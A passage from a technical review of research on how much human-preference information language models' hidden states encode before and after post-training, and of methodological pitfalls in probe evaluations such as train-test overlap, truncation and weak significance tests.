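The order part averaged +1.26. If the content part for some pair is −0.5, the network scores the rejected reply higher on content alone. But with the chosen reply first, the total is 0.76, so the original test would count the pair as correct. Using only the content part, which requires scoring every pair in both orders, gives an accuracy of 64.7%.

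The original version checked for order effects. When the replies swapped places, the scores moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94. This shows that the network responds to content, but a correlation cannot detect a constant added to every score.

The 84.5% came from overlap between training and test data. Kirin had turned each pair into two rows, the difference h_c − h_r with label 1 and its negative with label 0, and then split the rows at random into training and test sets. Many test rows were therefore negatives of training rows. Negating a row also negates a difference probe's score, so a probe that has memorised one row gets its negative right. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two rows per pair to probe models after six training methods, so its accuracies also depend on keeping both rows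 of a pair on the same side of the split.

The same mistake made the single-reply probe look worse than chance, at 21.75%. For 74% of test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training data. The two replies shared a conversation but had opposite labels, so the probe tended to give the test reply its partner's label, which was wrong. The first version cited the gap between 84.5% and 21.75% as evidence that the model represents preferences only as comparisons. After Kirin split the data by pair, the gap almost disappeared.

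Truncation affected the second version instead and lowered its accuracy. That version kept only the first 384 tokens of each text, which cut off the final replies in long conversations. This made the two texts identical in 615 of the 8,000 test pairs, and they were already identical in another 34. The probe scored these pairs exactly zero, which counted as an error, and the reported accuracy was 56.5%. Counting each tie as half correct raises it to 60.6%. The current version keeps the last 384 tokens.

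Kirin compared the base model with its fine-tuned versions only under this earlier protocol, using hidden states from all four passes. The difference probe reached 55.5% on the base model, 56.5% on Thinking and 57.0% on Ouro-RLTT, a version trained with reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. Only the 1.5-point gap between the base model and RLTT was distinguishable from zero. The same inputs were identical for all three models, so giving them half credit would raise each figure by about four points without changing the gaps. The comparison suggests that most of the readable preference information was present before this fine-tuning. But it doesn't isolate the effect of training on preferences, because at least RLTT's training targeted reasoning.

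### Preference information in pretrained models

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, found similarly small differences in three other model families. They trained probes on HH-RLHF and on two AI-labelled datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for the pretrained model and then for the post-trained one.

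| Model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2 → 57.7 | 62.6 → 62.8 | 77.7 → 79.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.5 → 61.0 | 60.2 → 62.3 | 79.0 → 80.4 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 57.7 → 59.4 | 62.1 → 60.0 | 75.3 → 76.3 |

No change exceeds 2.1 points, and the figures have margins of error of 1.5 to 4.0 points. This is the best evidence in the paper that pretrained models already encode much of what separates chosen from rejected answers. To check that the models hadn't memorised the labels, Galatolo and Beloucif also tested Llama 2, which came out four months before Nectar, and got 78.3%.

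Other measurements in the paper are harder to interpret. The distance between the average chosen and average rejected vectors grew by up to 40% after post-training, but accuracy depends on that distance relative to the spread of the vectors. Galatolo and Beloucif also report standardised distances (Cohen's d) of 2.63 to 3.75, which they call very large. Along a single direction, a distance of 2.63 would label about 90% of individual answers correctly, but the probes are far less accurate than that on most of these data. A distance computed over thousands of dimensions also adds up small chance differences in each, so the usual thresholds for a large effect don't apply.

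In one check, the researchers could distinguish the chosen and rejected groups when they averaged hidden states over the answer alone, but not when they included the prompt. The prompt's tokens could therefore have a large effect on Conklin and colleagues' soft-entropy estimates if their averages include them. Kirin's averages also included the conversation, but subtracting one reply's vector from the other's removes most of what the two texts share.

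The pattern was reversed for PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. The pretrained model's averages for chosen and rejected answers were clearly apart, while the post-trained model's were close together or indistinguishable. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that alignment erases preferences that differ from those the model was trained on. Their evidence is a plot of the vectors, not a comparison of probe accuracies before and after training, so the information may still be there in a form the plot doesn't show.

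### Using a probe to label training data

Galatolo and Beloucif then used probes to reduce the number of human labels that preference optimisation needs. They trained a probe on 500 labelled pairs, had it label up to 50,000 more, and used the resulting data to train models with DPO and three related methods. The models ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and had first gone through supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of example instructions and answers. Another language model, Qwen 2.5 14B, judged the trained models' answers.

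In small models, a probe on the hidden states identified the better answer much more accurately than asking the model directly. When asked, Qwen 3 0.6B picked the answer labelled as better in 49.8% of Nectar pairs, while the probe reached 75.3%. Larger models could state the preference when asked, and Qwen 3 14B reached 89.9% on Nectar. On HH-RLHF, none of the models tested exceeded 51.2% when asked.

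The clearest test of the probe's labels is to train models on them with DPO. On HH-RLHF, using the probe to extend 500 human labels to the larger dataset beat training directly on those 500 in four of five models. This advantage disappeared once direct training had between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels. Across all three datasets, DPO on probe labels won more often than it lost against DPO on random labels in 13 of 15 comparisons, but it lost to DPO on the 50,000 original labels in all 15. The probe's labels therefore contain preference information, but considerably less than the original labels do.

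On Nectar and UltraFeedback, models trained on probe labels with IPO, a variant of DPO with a different loss, lost to models trained on random labels in all ten comparisons. If random labels give better results than informative ones, something other than label quality is determining the outcome. The IPO results are therefore weak evidence for Galatolo and Beloucif's claim that IPO is the most robust method, which they base on models trained on probe labels often matching or beating those trained on the original labels.

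### Probes as replacements for model judges

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, used probes for a different purpose, to improve on language models as judges. They put both answers into one prompt, whereas Kirin's model processed each reply in a separate text with no mention of a comparison. The prompt asked which answer was better, and they completed the text once with Choice 1 and once with Choice 2. The probe used the difference between the final token's hidden states in the two completions.

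Before subtracting, they removed the average vector for each completion, which takes out the difference between the tokens "1" and "2" themselves. They then either fitted a linear probe to human labels or, without labels, took the direction along which the differences varied most. The second approach works only if that direction happens to correspond to the better choice.

On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people had compared, both kinds of probe reached an F1 score of about 0.8. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds.) Both did better than prompting the same model for its verdict, even when the researchers averaged the results over both answer orders. Across six other datasets of text quality and common-sense reasoning, the probes trained without labels beat prompting in nearly every case, with models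 ranging from 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. In the Gemma 2 family, probes trained on 5,000 labels also beat fine-tuning on the same labels, though Maiya and colleagues expect fine-tuning to do better with enough data.

The probes also carried over between tasks. In Llama 3.1 70B, a direction found without labels on news summaries reached an F1 of 0.99 at picking the sensible ending of a short story. Probes trained with labels transferred less well, and the directions they learned on different datasets were nearly at right angles. Many directions can evidently separate the same choices, so the weights of one trained probe don't identify a unique place where the model stores its judgement.

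Maiya and colleagues also tested whether the models use these directions when they judge. They removed a probe's direction from the last token's hidden state at every layer and asked for verdicts again. F1 changed by at most 0.03, which they take as evidence against the models using the direction. The models might use other directions that carry the same information. Or, because the probe uses the hidden state of a choice already written down, its direction may indicate whether that choice was right without helping the model make it.

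All the models in this study had been post-trained, so the study can't show whether post-training created the preference information. An F1 of 0.8 shows that a probe can recover a judgement when the prompt asks for a comparison, but the hidden states may not separate good from bad answers in ordinary use.

### Why accuracies from different datasets don't compare

Gemma 3 4B scored 58.2% on HH-RLHF and 77.7% on Nectar before any post-training. That difference of nearly 20 points between datasets is about nine times the largest change from post-training in Galatolo and Beloucif's table. We therefore can't tell which models contain more preference information by comparing Kirin's 61.5% with Maiya and colleagues' 0.8.

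Disagreement among raters is one reason. Galatolo and Beloucif cite an agreement rate of about 63% between HH-RLHF annotators and suggest that their probes are close to that ceiling. But agreement between two raters is lower than the accuracy a perfect predictor could reach. Suppose raters share one preference for each pair of responses, and each rater independently reports it correctly with probability p. Two raters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.63 when p is about 0.755. A probe that always identified the shared preference would match about 75.5% of the labels.

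On the same assumptions, a probe that matches 61.5% of the labels identifies the shared preference about 73% of the time, which is what it would score on a dataset with no labelling errors. Real errors are unlikely to be this uniform, so the calculation shows only how much labelling errors could lower the score.

Datasets also differ in how much the two answers in a pair differ. A fluent answer paired with a garbled one makes an easy test, while two samples from the same model usually make a hard one. A difference in length can help the probe on one dataset and not on another. Galatolo and Beloucif found that their probe's errors on Nectar involved pairs whose answers differed in length, while its errors on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback were concentrated among pairs of similar length. The studies also used different amounts of training data, from 500 to 32,000 pairs. To compare models fairly,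 researchers need to use the same pairs, data split and probe.

### Text-encoder baselines and shuffled labels

A probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that the information it uses is specific to the model under study. One way to check is to train the same kind of probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate network that turns text into vectors. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used this baseline for probes that predict which tasks a model chooses. Their probes were more accurate than the encoder baseline, and the gap widened on topics absent from the training data.

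If the encoder did equally well, the probe could be relying on properties that any good summary of the text contains, such as its topic. That is less likely if the probe beats the encoder, but the model may still just be representing the text in more detail rather than evaluating the answers. The encoder may also contain some evaluative information, as Gilg and colleagues acknowledge. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a cruder baseline, counts of short character sequences, to measure what surface wording alone can predict.

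Neither Kirin nor Galatolo and Beloucif report a text-encoder baseline for their preference probes. Their results show that preferences can be decoded from the hidden states, but not how much of the probes' accuracy any competent representation of the same text would give.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. When a probe has high accuracy but low selectivity, its accuracy may reflect its capacity to memorise more than the content of the hidden states.

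Most answers in a preference dataset occur only once, so memorising random labels shouldn't help a probe on new pairs. A control with shuffled labels should therefore score close to 50%, and a higher score points to a mistake in the test. If Kirin had randomly swapped which reply in each pair counted as chosen and then repeated the original division by row, a probe that memorised the training labels would have correctly predicted the labels of their negatives. The control would probably have scored well above chance and revealed the overlap. Shuffling the labels of individual rows would have hidden it, because a row and its negative would no longer always have had opposite labels.

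A probe that scores near 50% on shuffled labels may still rely on a shortcut. If raters favour longer answers, a probe that detects only length will also score near 50%, because shuffling breaks the link between length and label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a stricter control for a similar problem. Its probes predict success from hidden states at different positions in a chain of reasoning, and some positions have higher success rates than others. The control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate.

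One could adapt this to preferences by shuffling labels only among pairs with a similar difference in length. A probe that detects only length would then do about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, so any advantage on the real labels would have to come from something else.

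## Whether post-training leaves the model's general compression in place

Post-training could change what a model's hidden states retain about ordinary text as well as how well they separate preferred answers from rejected ones. Conklin and colleagues argue that post-training edits the information within a compression that pre-training has already set, but they have much more evidence about pre-training than about post-training.

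### How compression develops during pre-training

Conklin and colleagues mainly studied OLMo2, whose developers publish checkpoints from throughout pre-training. The researchers measured complexity and expressivity at these checkpoints on 10,000 samples of C4. In the 7B and 32B models, the hidden states first gain information about the text the model has to predict. They then lose information about the input, and expressivity and complexity become closer to equal. This second phase takes up most of pre-training. In the 7B model, it begins around when the loss on C4 starts to level off.

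In the second phase, the information the 7B model loses depends on how much text each label covers. At the token level, complexity falls while expressivity holds roughly steady, as the information bottleneck theory predicts. At the trigram and quadgram levels, both fall, but complexity falls by a larger factor. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a few words of preceding text and a few words of following text have nearly the same distribution, which makes it hard to compress one without the other.

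OLMo2 1B completes the first phase but then oscillates and drifts slowly away from the line. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of parameters to compress data of a given complexity. Results from two other families fit this idea. Pythia 1.4B saw about 300 billion tokens, against 4 trillion for OLMo2 1B, and goes through both phases. SmolLM2 1.7B saw 11 trillion and behaves like OLMo2 1B. Pythia 6.9B was still in the first phase late in its training, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to too little data. But the three families also differ in their training text and methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ratio of data to parameters.

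Conklin and colleagues also plotted 75 finished open-weight models, which cluster near the line. These include post-trained models, so post-training evidently doesn't move models far from it. However, a model can stay near the line while its complexity doubles, provided its expressivity roughly doubles too. Testing whether post-training changes complexity therefore requires comparing the same model before and after.

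### Preference information in Llama and Gemma

In an appendix, Conklin and colleagues compare preference information in checkpoints released from the end of pre-training and the end of post-training for two model families, Llama and Gemma. The post-trained Llama models consistently have more preference information than their earlier counterparts, including mid-trained ones. Mid-training is a late stage of pre-training, usually on more carefully chosen text. The post-trained Gemma 3 models also have more than their pre-trained versions, but earlier generations of Gemma show no significant pattern.

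The p-values come from a paired permutation test, which subtracts the earlier model's preference information from the later model's for each pair of checkpoints. If post-training made no difference, each result would be as likely to be negative as positive. The test therefore computes the average difference under every combination of plus and minus signs. The p-value is the fraction of combinations whose average is at least as large as the observed one.

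With n pairs there are 2ⁿ combinations of signs, so the p-value cannot be smaller than 1/2ⁿ, even if preference information rises in every pair. The minimum for a two-sided test is 2/2ⁿ, because it also counts the combination in which every difference is negative.

| Pairs | Sign combinations | Smallest one-sided p | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
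| 5 | 32 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

Conklin and colleagues print the significance values above their plots, but they don't state in the text how many pairs they tested or whether the test was one-sided. A family released in four sizes provides only four pairs, too few for the test to reach the usual threshold of 0.05 however large the increases are. The lack of a significant pattern in earlier Gemma models is therefore weak evidence that post-training left their preference information unchanged.

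Adding more sizes from one family would lower the smallest possible p-value, but it would add less evidence than it seems to. Models in a family usually share much of their training data and methods, so testing several sizes largely repeats one experiment. A consistent rise across Llama models is good evidence about how Llama's developers post-train, but weaker evidence about post-training in general.

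The rise in Llama is compatible with Galatolo and Beloucif's finding that probe accuracy on Llama 3.2 3B changed little after post-training. A probe's accuracy depends on both the distance between the averages for chosen and rejected answers and how much individual answers vary. If post-training increases both, preference information can rise while accuracy stays the same.

### The evidence that complexity barely changes

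In their main text, Conklin and colleagues write that post-training can increase preference information "while minimally changing their complexity", and they refer to the same appendix. The plots there show preference information against optimality, which can stay constant while expressivity and complexity both change. For example, if post-training lowered a model's complexity by a fifth, from 0.10 to 0.08, and its expressivity from 0.08 to 0.064, its optimality would still be 0.8.

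The claim may still be true. Conklin and colleagues measured complexity for their open-weight models and show it in other plots, but they don't tabulate the values or report a before-and-after test, so it is unclear what counts as a minimal change. Token complexity among the open models is at most 0.15 on their normalised scale, so a change of 0.01 could be large compared with the differences between models. It would be useful to compare the change from post-training with the change during the second phase of pre-training, and with the variation from redrawing the 100 reference directions.

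To show that complexity stays nearly constant, researchers would have to choose in advance the largest change that counts as negligible, then show that the true change is probably smaller. A non-significant difference wouldn't be enough, because with four pairs a two-sided test would come out non-significant even if complexity fell sharply in all four.

Conklin and colleagues normally estimate complexity on web text but preference information on Tulu's prompts and answers. Post-training also mostly uses prompts and answers, so it could change how a model represents them with little effect on how it represents web pages. Measuring complexity on the Tulu answers would test this and help explain the rise in preference information. If post-training made the hidden states cluster less tightly around a common direction, both preference information and complexity could rise. This explanation would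 be less likely if complexity on the same answers stayed level.

A model could have exactly the same complexity before and after post-training without keeping the same information. For example, if the words "walk", "walks", "talk" and "talks" are equally common, a representation that records only the verb has a complexity of 1 bit, and so does one that records only whether the word ends in "s". A model that went from the first to the second would keep its complexity but lose everything it had retained about the verb. Rotating every hidden state in the same way would also leave complexity unchanged on average, because the reference directions are equally likely to point anywhere.

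Conklin describes post-training differently in the essay for general readers. There, the target of the compression changes from the text that comes next to the answers people prefer. Information that matters only for continuing raw text "gets pushed out", and the compressed space "reorganizes" into "same weights, different geometry". Post-training does change the weights, so "same weights" presumably means that the network keeps its structure and size. The geometry can change while complexity stays constant, as the four-word example shows. But if the model lost information about raw text without gaining other information about it, complexity on C4 should fall, and the paper reports that it barely changes. The essay gives no measurements for this account.

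The usual training objective, which penalises KL divergence from the reference model, supports the paper's account. Its exact solution only reweights answers that the reference model could already write. To reweight them, the trained model still needs most of what the reference model used to predict text, at least for the answers it might give. Preference optimisation with a KL penalty therefore adds a goal without removing the original goal of predicting text. The argument is weaker for text unlike the training prompts, where the penalty has little direct effect.

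### Why released checkpoints can't isolate preference optimisation

The difference between a pre-trained checkpoint and a finished chat model reflects everything the developers did in between, including supervised fine-tuning and sometimes reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. Supervised fine-tuning alone could raise preference information by making the features that distinguish good answers more prominent in the hidden states.

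*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) gives some reason to suspect that supervised fine-tuning accounts for much of the change. It compares geometric structures in models' hidden states after different kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning moved these structures further from the base model than reinforcement learning did, and reinforcement learning that started from a fine-tuned model mostly stayed within the geometry that fine-tuning had produced. If Llama and Gemma behave similarly, a comparison before and after post-training, even of preference information, could mainly measure the effects of supervised fine-tuning.

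Separating the effects of the stages requires a checkpoint after each one. Conklin and colleagues leave a fuller assessment of the separate stages to future work, but another group has measured the geometry of hidden states at each stage.

### How each stage changes effective dimensionality

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many dimensions a model's hidden states effectively use. They ran 15,000 sequences of web text through each model and kept the last layer's hidden state for the last token of each sequence. They then computed the covariance matrix of these vectors. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the hidden states vary along them, and each eigenvalue σᵢ is the variance along one of them. With pᵢ as direction i's share of the total variance, the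 effective rank is

RankMe = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If hidden states vary equally in four directions and not at all in any other, RankMe is 4. If one direction has 70% of the variance and three others have 10% each, RankMe is about 2.6.

A second measure, eigenspectrum decay, describes how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next. In language models the eigenvalues roughly follow a power law,

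σᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

A larger α means fewer directions hold most of the variance. With α = 1, the tenth direction has a tenth as much variance as the first, and with α = 0.5 it has about a third as much. Unlike RankMe, α doesn't depend on how many dimensions the hidden states have.

Li and colleagues found three phases in the pre-training of OLMo2 and Pythia models. RankMe, a measure of effective dimensionality, drops quickly while the learning rate is still ramping up, then grows two- to threefold, then falls again. The last two phases resemble the expansion and compression that Conklin and colleagues describe. However, Li and colleagues found the pattern even in models below 1B parameters, whereas OLMo2 1B never compresses much in Conklin and colleagues' measurements. A fall in effective dimensionality therefore doesn't guarantee that a model gets closer to the information bottleneck line.

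Li and colleagues studied post-training using Tülu 3.1 8B, which starts from Llama 3.1 8B and goes through three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR rewards answers that pass an automatic check, such as a mathematics answer that matches the known solution. The researchers reran the first two stages with the original settings to get intermediate checkpoints. RankMe rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then fell steadily during RLVR. They plot these changes but do not give their size in the text. The two- to threefold growth applies only to pre-training.

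These results come from one model and one sequence of training stages, so the directions of change may not hold elsewhere. The fall in dimensionality during RLVR also isn't evidence that reinforcement learning on preferences reduces dimensionality, because verifiable rewards don't use preference labels. Testing that would require running reinforcement learning with a reward model from the same starting checkpoint.

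Li and colleagues explain the growth under DPO by comparing its loss with contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell matching examples from non-matching ones. With r̂_c and r̂_r as the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, one can write DPO's loss for a pair as

−log[exp(r̂_c) / (exp(r̂_c) + exp(r̂_r))]

The DPO loss has the same form as a contrastive loss with one non-matching example, and earlier work on images found that contrastive training increases effective dimensionality. The analogy makes a similar increase under DPO plausible but doesn't show that it had to happen. Contrastive training on images compares whole vectors, while DPO compares two numbers, and a model could in principle widen the gap between those numbers by changing its hidden states along a single direction.

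### Dimensionality and behaviour

Li and colleagues connect the growth under supervised fine-tuning to memorising specific instructions at the expense of robustness. To test this, they took OLMo2 1B checkpoints from different points in pre-training and fine-tuned each on the chosen answers from HH-RLHF. With more pre-training, the fine-tuned models had lower loss on held-out HH-RLHF data but higher loss on AlpacaFarm, another set of instructions and answers. They also fine-tuned the checkpoints on either HH-RLHF or AlpacaFarm and had another language model compare the results. The HH-RLHF versions' win rate fell from 14% to 9% as pre-training got longer.

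These experiments show that later checkpoints are more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data, as Li and colleagues also conclude. The experiments don't show that growth in dimensionality during fine-tuning makes a model less robust, because they vary the length of pre-training, not how much fine-tuning raises RankMe.

The RLVR comparison used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. On AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems, the model after 2,400 steps of RLVR scored higher than the DPO model it started from at 16 attempts, but lower at 256. This can happen when training makes some solutions more likely and others less likely. Suppose one model solves each of two problems on 2% of attempts, and another solves the first problem on half its attempts and never solves the second. With 16 attempts per problem, the first model averages 28% and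 the second 50%. With 256 attempts, the first model averages 99% and the second still averages 50%.

The fall in RankMe accompanied this loss of variety, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are mainly correlational. Another of their experiments shows why lower dimensionality doesn't have to mean less information. When they kept only the ten directions with the most variance in OLMo2 7B, its accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 97.0% to 15.5%. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 96.6%. The model needed information in directions with comparatively little variance, where a measure weighted by variance could easily miss a change. Shrinking a direction also lowers its share of the variance, but no information is lost unless the direction is flattened entirely.

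### How complexity can stay level while dimensionality grows

Li and colleagues' results are consistent with complexity barely changing. RankMe measures only the overall spread of the hidden states, while complexity also depends on the spread within each token's group. Suppose the overall entropy is 0.60 before post-training and the average entropy within each token's group is 0.50, so complexity is 0.10. If post-training spreads the hidden states out and raises both entropies by 0.05, complexity stays at 0.10. The additional spread would then reflect something other than the current token, such as earlier words or the type of answer the model is writing.

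The two groups also measured different hidden states. Conklin and colleagues average over every layer and token, which dilutes a change confined to the last layer, while Li and colleagues use only the last token in the last layer. Soft entropy also doesn't depend on the lengths of the vectors, whereas a few unusually long vectors can dominate a covariance matrix and lower RankMe. The formula for RankMe applies to vectors whose average has been subtracted, which removes a common direction that could strongly affect soft entropy.

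Alternatively, the effects of the stages may partly cancel out. If supervised fine-tuning and DPO expand the hidden states and later reinforcement learning contracts them, comparing only the first and last checkpoints could show little change even though each stage had a substantial effect. Measuring complexity at every Tülu checkpoint, on the same text and layers as RankMe, would distinguish between these explanations.

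Measurements of the weights give another reason not to equate a stable network with a stable representation. *GRRR* (2026) examines 29 transitions between checkpoints and finds that post-training leaves the singular values of the weight matrices almost unchanged. These are the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks vectors along particular directions. Even in a case of aggressive supervised fine-tuning, the singular values before and after had a cosine similarity of 0.99993. According to *GRRR*, post-training mainly redistributes a matrix's effect across directions.

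Changing only a weight matrix's singular vectors can alter the dimensionality of the hidden states. For example, if inputs have standard deviations of 2 and 1 along two axes, a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second produces outputs with standard deviations of 4 and 0.5. Nearly all the variance then lies in one direction, and RankMe is about 1.08. A matrix that halves the first coordinate and doubles the second has the same singular values, but its outputs have standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a RankMe of about 1.65. The near-constant singular values in *GRRR* are therefore compatible with the growth that Li and colleagues observed.

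### Compression as code length

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses lossless compression, in which a decoder can recover the original text exactly, to study the persistence of pre-training. A model that predicts text well can encode it in few bits, because a token it gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 1/8, for example, takes 3 bits. The total over a text is the loss that pre-training minimises, measured in bits.

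Code length depends only on the model's output probabilities, so it can change when the model's complexity doesn't. Suppose the next token is A 80% of the time and B otherwise, and a model assigns exactly those probabilities. The average code length is 0.72 bits. Doubling the weights in the final step that turns a hidden state into probabilities would raise A's probability to about 94% and the average code length to 0.89 bits. The hidden states, and therefore the model's complexity, would stay the same. If a model's outputs return towards their earlier distribution, that is therefore only indirect evidence about its hidden states.

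Ji and colleagues model training as joint compression of a large pre-training dataset D₁, a small alignment dataset D₂, and a still smaller dataset D₃ that disturbs the model. They derive that a small increase in D₃ changes the normalised compression rate on D₂ faster than on D₁, by a factor proportional to |D₁| / |D₂|. If the pre-training data are 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the effect on the alignment data is on the order of 1,000 times larger. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. They call the resulting tendency to return to pre-trained behaviour "elasticity".

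The derivation assumes that a model learns from the combined data, with each dataset weighted by its size. In practice, post-training follows pre-training, and developers choose its learning rate and how often to repeat the data, so a small dataset can have far more influence than its size suggests. The derivation also assumes a particular heavy-tailed distribution of probabilities within each dataset, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation. The derivation gives a reason to expect elasticity, but experiments are needed to show that real models have it.

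### Moving backwards along a fine-tuning run

In the first experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained model on three equal portions of a dataset, saved a checkpoint after each, and collected each checkpoint's answers to held-out prompts. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers, which they call forward alignment, and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers, which they call inverse alignment. Training loss was lower for inverse alignment in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models, three datasets and three pairs of checkpoints. The differences ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096.

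Ji and colleagues conclude that moving back towards pre-training is easier than moving away from it. However, the two directions use different target answers. The loss on a set of answers equals their entropy plus the KL divergence from the distribution that produced them to the model's. If the earlier checkpoint gives more predictable answers, the inverse loss will be lower even when both models are equally far from their targets. Subtracting the entropy of each set of answers would remove this advantage. The later checkpoint has also had more fine-tuning on the same task, which may help it fit either set.

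The second experiment tests more directly how long the effects of fine-tuning last. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of either positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models that had seen more positive or safe examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower after the opposite training. The decline slowed after an initial drop. In further tests, this initial drop was faster in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pre-training.

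Ji and colleagues interpret the fast drop as a rebound towards the pre-trained distribution. But they scored only how positive or safe the models' answers were, not how close the models came to their pre-trained state, and training on negative reviews would make answers more negative with or without a rebound. A model that starts with a higher score also has further to fall, although that doesn't explain why the models with more positive training ended lower.

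The reversal took only a few hundred examples, far too few to teach a model to write fluent negative reviews from scratch, so the earlier training on positive reviews must have left most of that ability intact. This fits the view that fine-tuning mostly changes which existing abilities a model uses. But the fine-tuning involved at most 10,000 examples, and the experiment doesn't show whether a much longer post-training run would leave as much of the earlier ability intact.

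## What different preference-training methods change inside a model

Sinha and colleagues isolated the effects of preference optimisation better than a comparison of released checkpoints can. They took three instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B and Qwen3 4B) and trained six copies of each on UltraFeedback data, using a different preference method for each copy.

The training used low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze the original weights and add the product of two thin matrices to each selected weight matrix. For a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, an adapter of rank 16 has about 98,000 trainable numbers, compared with 9.4 million in the matrix itself. The adapters covered only the attention matrices, which move information between tokens.

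### Six training objectives

| Method | What training increases | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | A reward model's score for the model's own answers, minus a KL penalty | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| GRPO | The probability of the model's own answers that score above the average for the same prompt | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| DPO | The chosen answer's implicit reward relative to the rejected answer's | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| SimPO | The chosen answer's average log-probability per token relative to the rejected answer's, with no reference model | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
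| ORPO | The chosen answer's probability, plus its odds relative to the rejected answer's, with no reference model | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| KTO | The implicit reward of single answers labelled desirable, while lowering that of undesirable ones | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out the losses side by side. SimPO's is

L_SimPO = −log σ((β / |y_c|) log π(y_c | x) − (β / |y_r|) log π(y_r | x) − γ)

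where |y| is an answer's length in tokens and γ is a margin by which the chosen answer should lead. ORPO's is

L_ORPO = −log p_c − λ log σ(log(odds_c / odds_r)), with odds = p / (1 − p)

Here p_c and p_r are the geometric means of the token probabilities in the chosen and rejected answers. The first term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer. If p_c is 0.5 and p_r is 0.2, the odds are 1 and 0.25, so their ratio is 4 and the second term is 0.22λ.

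The six runs differ in their training settings and data as well as their objectives. ORPO's learning rate is ten times that of DPO, SimPO and KTO. Sinha and colleagues set the KL penalty's weight to 0.05 for PPO but to zero for GRPO, which normally includes the penalty. They used three versions of UltraFeedback to suit the different methods, and they don't name the reward model used for PPO and GRPO.

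### Probe accuracy before and after training

For each preference pair, Sinha and colleagues ran both answers through the model and subtracted the rejected answer's final hidden state from the chosen answer's. They trained a linear probe at every layer to distinguish these differences from the same vectors with their signs flipped, using 10,000 pairs and five-fold cross-validation. The table gives each model's best accuracy in per cent, with the layer in brackets.

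| Method | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 76.6 (19) | 84.4 (11) | 89.0 (24) |
| KTO | 92.2 (22) | 95.8 (24) | 97.0 (25) |
| GRPO | 81.8 (19) | 94.6 (13) | 94.8 (20) |
| PPO | 76.6 (18) | 84.7 (11) | 89.0 (22) |
| SimPO | 76.6 (18) | 84.6 (11) | 89.1 (24) |
| DPO | 76.7 (18) | 80.3 (13) | 84.7 (20) |
| ORPO | 76.9 (18) | 78.6 (25) | 85.4 (22) |

KTO and GRPO made the preferred answer easier to read from the hidden states in all three models. PPO and SimPO changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. DPO and ORPO lowered it by 3.6 to 5.8 points on Llama and Qwen but barely changed it on SmolLM3. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.4 points, so the choice of test pairs probably doesn't explain the larger changes. But there is only one training run for each method and model, so a second run might give a different result.

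The absolute accuracies look suspiciously high. Galatolo and Beloucif's probes reached 62.3% on UltraFeedback with a post-trained Llama 3.2 3B, about 22 points lower. Sinha and colleagues don't say whether they avoided the overlap between training and test rows that inflated Kirin's first results. If they split the rows at random, about 80% of test rows would have had their negatives in the training data. A probe that memorised every training row and was 62% accurate on everything else would then score about 92%. The two studies may also differ in which pairs they used and how they trained the probes, so the gap doesn't prove an overlap. If there was one, some of the differences between methods could reflect how easily a probe can memorise a model's hidden states.

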